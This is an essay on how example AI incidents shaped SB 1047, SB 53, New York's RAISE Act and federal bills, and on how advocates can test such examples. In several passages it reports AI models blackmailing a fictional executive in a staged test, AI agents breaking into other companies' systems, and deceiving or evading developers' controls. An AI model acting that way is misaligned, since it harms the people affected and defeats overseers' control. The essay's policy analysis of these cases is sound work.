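The idea of autonomous crime seems to have come from a legal difficulty rather than an event. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, which a court can't easily find in a machine. The drafters therefore asked whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime. SB 1047 had already covered extortion, along with every other crime that requires intent, a year before Anthropic published its blackmail test. The word "extortion" in SB 53 therefore probably didn't come from that test, although the test was published a few months before the governor signed the law.

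A staged test did clearly influence another part of SB 53. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, including a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The duty applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and whoever wrote that phrase must have known of such tests. The law exempts the kind of experiment that made the danger famous, which is sensible because the developers who looked hardest for deception would otherwise have to file the most reports.

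The dispute over uplift also shaped the wording. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final version excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. In a discussion of *my takes on sb 1047*, one reader feared that developers would be liable for any information an ordinary person didn't already know. Another replied that the test was whether an ordinary person had access to it, a much harder test for a prosecutor to meet. SB 53 dropped the reference to an ordinary person and excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form.

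### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply. Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9.

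Supporters' examples stayed close to the bill's definition. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning of wider access to biological weapons and of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Wiener also argued that the largest developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required.

Opponents replied that these dangers were imaginary. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, told the *Financial Times* that the bill created massive liabilities for "science-fiction risks". Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

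The charge had some force against the early version, which exempted developers from most duties only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. It is hard to rule out a capability nobody has ever seen. But the bill's threshold for damage was realistic. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed computers around the world with a faulty software update. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, more than ten times the bill's threshold.

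Opponents also had vivid examples, including the jailed developer. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others might misuse their software. The early version of the bill did require companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest failure of foresight would not have been a crime. Legislators removed the provision in August, though people remember a warning about prison more easily than an amendment.

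Another example was the start-up ruined by the bill. thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer spending less than $100 million on training would have had no duties under the bill except some whistleblower protections. This does not answer a stronger version of the argument. Many start-ups build on models that large companies such as Meta release for anyone to modify, and a large company might stop releasing them if it could be liable for what others did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument against the bill.

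Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message of September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic uses. He said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and didn't dismiss the possibility as fiction. But earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he needed to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, so the opponents' charge may have had some influence.

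### What changed before SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to study how the state should regulate frontier models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that their report, which stressed transparency, gave Wiener a green light to rewrite SB 53 in July 2025. The main changes from SB 1047 were these:

- Developers no longer had a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. They had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents.
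- They no longer had to be able to shut a model down. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that July's version required them only to disclose whether they could.
- The full set of duties applied only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.
- The threshold for damage doubled to $1 billion, and a fall in the value of a company's shares did not count.

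According to a later analysis by the same California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the last amendments made some incidents reportable only if they caused actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

The governor's main stated objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which still regulates models by their size and leaves out small specialised ones. SB 53 also added the item that sounds most like science fiction, a model that evades its developer's control. The catastrophes in the definition therefore probably did not stop the first bill. SB 53's duties were much cheaper for companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. The experts' report also gave the governor a reason to change course, and a year of research had made the dangers somewhat easier to believe. No record shows how much each of these influences mattered, but calling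 a bill "science fiction" evidently works better against a law that exposes companies to lawsuits than against one that makes them publish documents.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's proposed changes as a complete rewrite, largely in California's language, though legislators won back some of their provisions. New York thus adopted a definition that came out of a legislative fight in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison shows that the two laws still differ on reporting deadlines. New York requires a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January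 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The lists in two federal bills

On the day that Newsom signed SB 53, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation before deploying them, or pay penalties of $1 million a day. The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists what the term includes:

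- loss of control
- the risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists turn a system into a weapon
- threats to critical infrastructure
- major harm to civil liberties, economic competition or labour markets
- "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding capabilities

The list sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss, so the Hugging Face break-in would count. A low threshold is reasonable because the list mainly sets out what officials should study. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supporter's analysis, welcomes the bill as a step towards preventing existential risks and finds only small faults in it.

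The list also combines the security and jobs frames, which gives more legislators an example they care about. But the items need different remedies. Testers can check before release whether a model deceives its operators, but not whether it will damage the labour market, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined this to include any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that under the bill introduced in late September, a system had to beat people at most tasks or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold,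 until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules.

The most disputed part is a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three of these traits: the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, adds hacking past restrictions and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, fund or even possess a system with any one of these traits.

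*Reason* argues that this would outlaw the models that leading developers already have, and the sponsors themselves announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Taken literally, the trait of deceiving humans might also cover a program that bluffs at poker.

The ban is broad because of the examples its sponsors chose. The agents that broke out in the summer of 2026 were not superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence alone would not have covered them. The list of precursors connects the ban to those incidents by covering existing models. Supporters can answer that the bill's whole purpose is to stop the most powerful systems, but they then have to defend a ban on present models openly, which is harder than defending a ban on a machine nobody has built.

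The wording matters more because of the penalties. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and *Reason* notes that this applies even to reckless violations. Opponents can quote the bill directly to show that developers could be jailed, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had to stretch a perjury clause to make that argument.

### A harm just below the threshold

Suppose an AI agent working unsupervised breaks into the control computers of several water companies and wrecks their pumps. Engineers shut off the supply in time, so nobody is hurt, but repairs cost $900 million.

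This $900 million attack would have been a critical harm under SB 1047, because it hit critical infrastructure and cost more than $500 million. Under SB 53, it falls $100 million short of the threshold for a catastrophe. It also wouldn't be reportable as a loss of control, which requires a death or an injury. A second $900 million attack a week later might not change this, though a court could treat the two as a single incident. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would count either attack regardless of its cost. The Sanders–Casar bill would have banned the agent before the first attack because it was capable of carrying one out.

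The gap is smaller than it looks, because SB 53 defines the risk of harm rather than harm that has already happened. A developer whose model had done $900 million of damage could hardly call $1 billion of damage unforeseeable, and its safety framework would have to address that risk.

SB 53's limits on the kind of harm it covers are a bigger problem than its limits on size. Suppose a model gives bad advice to the operators of a power grid, they follow it, and 60 people die in the blackout. SB 53's definition would not cover this even if 6,000 people died, because the case involves no weapon, cyberattack or crime, the model has not evaded anyone's control, and people made the final decision. SB 1047's clause on other grave harms might have covered it. The items that remain in SB 53 all describe an attacker or a rogue machine, as the examples behind them did, and none describes an ordinary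 mistake. Suicides linked to chatbots also fall outside the definition, partly because they happen one at a time, and California dealt with them in a separate law.

Drafters still have good reasons to prefer a short, concrete list. Companies can't test a model for "other grave harms" the way they can test whether it gives expert help with a pathogen. With a numerical threshold, such as more than 50 deaths, courts don't have to decide whether 40 deaths are "mass casualties". American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand what it forbids. That makes "could lead to" a riskier phrase in a bill with prison sentences than "comparable severity" would have been in SB 1047, which relied on civil penalties.

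Legislators can revise a concrete list as they learn more. According to the findings in SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require additional legislation. California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. Those updates would have kept the law current as models grew, but adding ordinary mistakes to SB 53's list would take another bill.

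## Choosing and testing an example for alignment work

Because an example affects both the remedy people ask for and the wording of the law, advocates should choose it with a specific provision in mind. Suppose a research group wants Congress to spend $50 million a year on tools that monitor AI agents. The software would record what an agent does, alert people when it strays from its task, and let them pause it. The group has three candidate examples:

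- a real intrusion, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models
- a staged test, Anthropic's blackmail experiment
- an extinction story, the ending of *AI 2027* in which the company keeps racing and its AI systems kill everyone

### Scoring the candidates

The table scores each example on five questions, with 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. The scores are judgements, so someone who opposes the proposal would be a good person to check them.

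| Question | Hugging Face break-in | Blackmail test | *AI 2027* ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the proposal have prevented it? | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Can a sceptic verify it? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Does it survive being quoted alone by an opponent? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it hold up without a date or a long chain of steps? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is it safe to show? | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The break-in is an imperfect example for the proposal. Better tools might have alerted people a month sooner, when OpenAI's agents first crossed the company's internet boundary. But people let the tests continue after two later alerts, so an opponent could fairly argue that OpenAI had monitoring and ignored it. *AI 2027* has the same weakness, because the researchers in the story find signs of deception and the company keeps racing anyway.

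The group could change the provision so that the tools automatically pause an agent until someone has reviewed the alert. Or it could use as its example the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found only months later. The money would pay for detecting such break-ins earlier. The January case is less well known, but that matters little, because most people in Engagious' focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in either.

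The blackmail test fits the proposal best. A tool that checked outgoing emails could have held the threat before it reached the fictional executive.

Any example the group uses should describe the moment when the tool would have acted. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants what hadn't worked in the science-funding stories, about 13% of the substantive complaints came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy.

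To answer the third question, the group can write the harshest accurate sentence an opponent could say. For the break-in, it might be "OpenAI switched off the safeguards, told its models to hack, and they hacked." That criticism weakens the example, but OpenAI didn't tell the models to hack Hugging Face. For the blackmail test, it is "The researchers closed off the other options until the model did it", which leaves a listener with little reason to worry. Asking this question about the Policy Analysis Market's sample bets would have ruled them out before any senator saw them.

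All three examples are safe to describe, though repeating the break-in live might teach someone how to exploit a similar flaw. Bioweapon demonstrations are harder to do safely, because the details a sceptic would need to verify them would also help an attacker.

The scores should not be added up, because an example that endangers people should be ruled out however well it does otherwise. The *AI 2027* ending is ruled out here because it fails three questions, though an extinction story may suit a different proposal. In Johanna's experiment, the fearful article increased support for a pause in AI development the most. The blackmail test stays in for now because better wording might fix its one failure.

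### A test that includes the opponents

An example that persuades people in a survey may stop persuading them once they hear opposing arguments. *Competing with big business* (Scully, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 6,000 Australian adults and four policies, which would tax alcohol, tax sugary drinks, or end sports sponsorship by the makers of either. Participants heard a mock radio segment. The control group heard only a short introduction to the health problem. The others also heard an advocate's arguments, in some cases with a warning about what the industry would say, a mother's story about protecting her teenage daughter, or both.

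About two weeks later, 3,285 of them returned and heard an industry spokesperson argue against the policy. The table shows how much higher each group's support was than the control group's, on a seven-point scale.

| Message | Straight away | After the industry's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 0.11 (not statistically significant) | 0.26 |
| Arguments and warning | 0.09 (not statistically significant) | 0.31 |
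| Arguments and story | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Arguments, warning and story | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.28 |

By the second survey, all four messages had an effect, and none did significantly better than the arguments alone. A researcher who stopped after the first survey would have concluded that only the story worked. Among people who took both surveys, average support fell from 4.87 to 3.79 after the industry's reply, a much larger change than any of the advocate's messages produced.

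The experiment has two weaknesses that the monitoring group can avoid. First, the control segment lasted about 18 seconds and the one with the story about five minutes, so the groups differed in how long they had thought about the subject. Second, everyone in the second survey heard the industry's reply, so, as Scully and colleagues acknowledge, they can't tell whether the messages protected people against the reply or simply became more persuasive with time.

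For the monitoring proposal, a computer would randomly assign each participant to one of four texts of similar length:

- a neutral description of the proposal (the control group)
- the description with a plain argument for it
- the same argument with the real intrusion
- the same argument with the staged test

Half of each group, again chosen at random, would then read the opponents' best reply, for instance that AI companies are rich enough to pay for their own monitoring. Comparing the halves shows how much damage the reply does. Comparing each example with the plain argument shows whether the example adds anything, which a test with only an untreated control group can't show.

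The main outcome to measure should be support for the provision itself, with its cost, as in "Congress should spend $50 million a year on tools that monitor AI agents." Concern about AI is a poor substitute. In Engagious' groups, people backed specific safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and the As-If Machine's science story made the issue feel much closer while barely changing policy views. It also helps to measure support for a rival remedy, such as a ban on AI agents. If the intrusion raises support for a ban by ten points and for monitoring by two, it helps the case for a ban more than the case for monitoring.

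### How many people

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect the group wants to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. These choices enter the formula as 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a rise in support from p₁ to p₂, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

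For a rise from 50% to 55%, that is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. For an average on a rating scale, the formula is simpler. With an effect of d standard deviations,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.16 SD, the size of the As-If Machine's advantage over a written story on science funding, takes about 610 people per group (15.68 / 0.0256). Detecting the five-point rise takes more people because it is only 0.1 SD. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer near 50% is 0.5, or 50 points.

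The effect is squared in both formulas, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for 300 people per group, enough to detect 0.23 SD with 80% power. A study of that size would detect a true effect of 0.16 SD only about half the time. When it did, it would tend to overestimate the effect, because only estimates of about 0.16 SD or more reach statistical significance.

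The monitoring test needs 6,240 people in the final survey, 1,560 for each of the four texts. If only 55% return for that survey, as in Australia, the test has to start with about 11,400. This sample is large enough to detect a five-point difference between two texts only if the analysis combines people who read the reply with those who didn't. Testing whether the reply cancels a five-point gain requires a larger sample, about 3,100 people in each of the four groups compared, because it involves comparing two differences, each with its own random error.

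The second survey matters because persuasion fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first and 1.9 at a later follow-up. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An advocate's five-point gain could easily shrink to two points, and detecting that would take about 9,800 people per group. So if the second survey detects no effect, a small one may still remain. An organization that can't recruit that many people should test one example against the plain argument instead of running four underpowered groups.

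Even a large test measures persuasion under unusually good conditions, since researchers pay people to read the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, similarly argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. A message test is better for choosing between examples than for predicting how many voters a campaign will win.

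### What 30 people can show

With 30 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on a difference in support is about 25 percentage points, which is too large to compare examples reliably. But 30 people are enough to find out how listeners misunderstand an example. If one listener in ten would misunderstand it in a particular way, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one of the 30 will.

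A simple test is to read people the example and ask them the next day to retell it in a sentence or two. If most of them say that an AI blackmailed its boss but leave out that the scenario had closed off its alternatives, the wording has failed even before journalists paraphrase it.

Focus groups also reveal objections the researchers hadn't thought of. Engagious had expected discussion of present-day worries to make listeners receptive to warnings of catastrophe, but had not foreseen that they would also need a real case. Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did. Both objections are good candidates for the opponents' reply in the larger test. Engagious also tried an optimistic script against regulation, but many participants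 didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. Testing an example only against that script would not show how it fares against a more convincing opponent.

If the real audience is a committee's staff, a few conversations with former staffers may be more useful than another thousand survey responses. Former staffers can point out that another agency already funds such tools, or that the committee has no authority over the money.

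### Conditions that survive a headline

Descriptions of the blackmail test should state its main condition along with the result. Adams, Challenger and colleagues, in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, caveats about cause and effect, or both. The offices could accept or refuse the suggestions.

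When a press release made claims that matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% otherwise. Only 20% of news stories included a caveat when the press release had one, and none did when it didn't. These figures compare the releases as the offices sent them out, not as they were randomly assigned, so other differences between the releases could explain the gaps. The differences were much smaller in the randomised comparison (56% against 52% for headlines), partly because many offices refused the changes and many control releases were already cautious. There was no sign that cautious press releases got less coverage.

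The condition under which the behavior occurred belongs in the headline and the first sentence. In "AI models resort to blackmail; researchers caution that the scenario was artificial," the second half will be cut because the headline makes sense without it. "With other options closed off, AI models resorted to blackmail" is harder to cut because an editor would have to remove the part that explains what happened.

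Stating uncertainty as a numerical range also seems to reduce trust less than stating it in vague words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. In the first, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence explaining that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence made a statistically significant difference.

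For the blackmail test, the equivalent is to give the control condition's rate of zero alongside Claude Opus 4's 96%. That is more informative than "results may not generalise", and probably more credible. But no range can express the largest uncertainty, because nobody knows how often an AI agent in ordinary use would meet such a situation.

### Warning people about the reply

In psychology, inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument, showing them a weak form of it and explaining what is wrong with it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested how long inoculation protects people, in five experiments with 11,759 participants. In one, participants estimated what share of scientists agree that people are causing global warming, then read a misleading petition suggesting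 that scientists were divided. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among participants who had not been warned about the petition, but rose from 85% to 92% among those who had first read a warning about it.

The warning's effect was 0.74 SD immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. Among people who reread the warning around the eighth day, the effect was 0.48 SD at the end of the month, though this was not statistically different from a single reading. How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how much people remembered, so a short warning that people can repeat is probably better than a thorough one.

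*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, which found that such warnings improved people's judgement of what to believe without causing general distrust, a common worry. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

Advance warnings seem to work less well for policies than for facts. In Australia, people who had heard the warning about the drinks industry were only 0.05 points more supportive of the tax after the industry's reply than people who had heard the arguments alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning can correct a petition that misstates what scientists think, but a correction doesn't settle whether a tax is worth having, because that is partly a question of values.

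The usual criticism of the blackmail test, that it was rigged, is also partly true, since the researchers did tune the scenario until blackmail became likely. The group would therefore mislead its audience by warning them that this criticism is misleading. It can instead say: "You will hear that the researchers gave the model no good options. That's true. They wanted to know whether its training would stop it from blackmailing someone even then. The test can't show how often this would happen in a real office." This is somewhat less persuasive, but it leaves opponents less to reveal.

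### When a true example misleads

One real case proves that something can happen. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, supports the claim that AI agents can break into other companies' systems, but not that they usually turn on their owners. An advocate who describes a case accurately still deceives listeners when expecting them to draw conclusions the advocate knows are wrong about how often such things happen, how bad they usually are, or what causes them.

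Including the number of cases in which nothing happened often helps. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs before disclosing break-ins at three organisations. But that figure can make the risk look too small, because many of those runs may have given the model no opportunity to break out.

The message test makes this problem worse because it picks the wording that persuades the most people, which may well be wording that exaggerates the danger. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could make even a manufactured risk feel personally relevant. Their participants knew the general scenario in advance, but someone else could run the system without telling people the scenario first.

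One safeguard is to measure readers' accuracy as well as their support. The group could give some participants the short example and others a full account of the incident, including its limits, and ask everyone how common such break-ins are. If readers of the short version give much higher estimates, the short version misleads them, and the group should rewrite it even if it won more support. The group could also show the full account to people who supported the proposal after reading the short version, and ask whether they still do. If many change their minds, their support depended on what the short version left out.

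### Repeated alarms

Each alarming example may also affect how people respond to the next one. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes tornadoes a useful test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and matched their answers to local records. Roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm. The local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people reported taking shelter or other protective action.

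Other studies had different results. Lim and colleagues describe one by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for differences such as the tornadoes' strength. In another study, false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service, but so did tornadoes that arrived without a warning. Deaths are better evidence than people's own reports of what they did, though areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

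Even accurate warnings can lose their effect through repetition. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. The response was strong in the first months of the war and much weaker by the summer of 2022. The decline was steepest where people had recently spent the most time under alert, and neither false alarms nor a switch to closer shelters explained it. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

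AI warnings are probably more likely to cause fatigue than tornado warnings or Ukraine's air-raid alerts. People in tornado country know that tornadoes come, and Ukrainians could see the damage, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and more than a billion people use AI, mostly without harm. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that a warning's effect may wane when many safe experiences follow it. On the other hand, people have to take shelter every time a siren sounds, while a voter who hears about another AI incident usually has nothing to do, so ignoring it saves no effort.

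How an advocate phrases a warning may matter as much as how often they give it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, argues that people stop complying mainly when they hear each alert as a yes-or-no prediction that then fails. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. A forecast that AI will escape control in 2027 can visibly fail, but no single year can disprove a forecast of a 10% chance within a decade. The probability is safer for the speaker but harder to hold anyone to, so an honest forecaster should also say what evidence would lower it.

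The same study reports that the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière seemed justified in retrospect, although no eruption followed, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and two other volcanoes drew lasting criticism. If the monitoring group believes the danger is real, it can't protect its credibility by waiting for certainty.

But a bad alarm also harms other groups. After people learned that the US Air Force's drone experiment had never happened, sceptics could cite the story against researchers who had nothing to do with it. An exaggerated example may win one group its $50 million and make the next group's accurate warning harder to believe.
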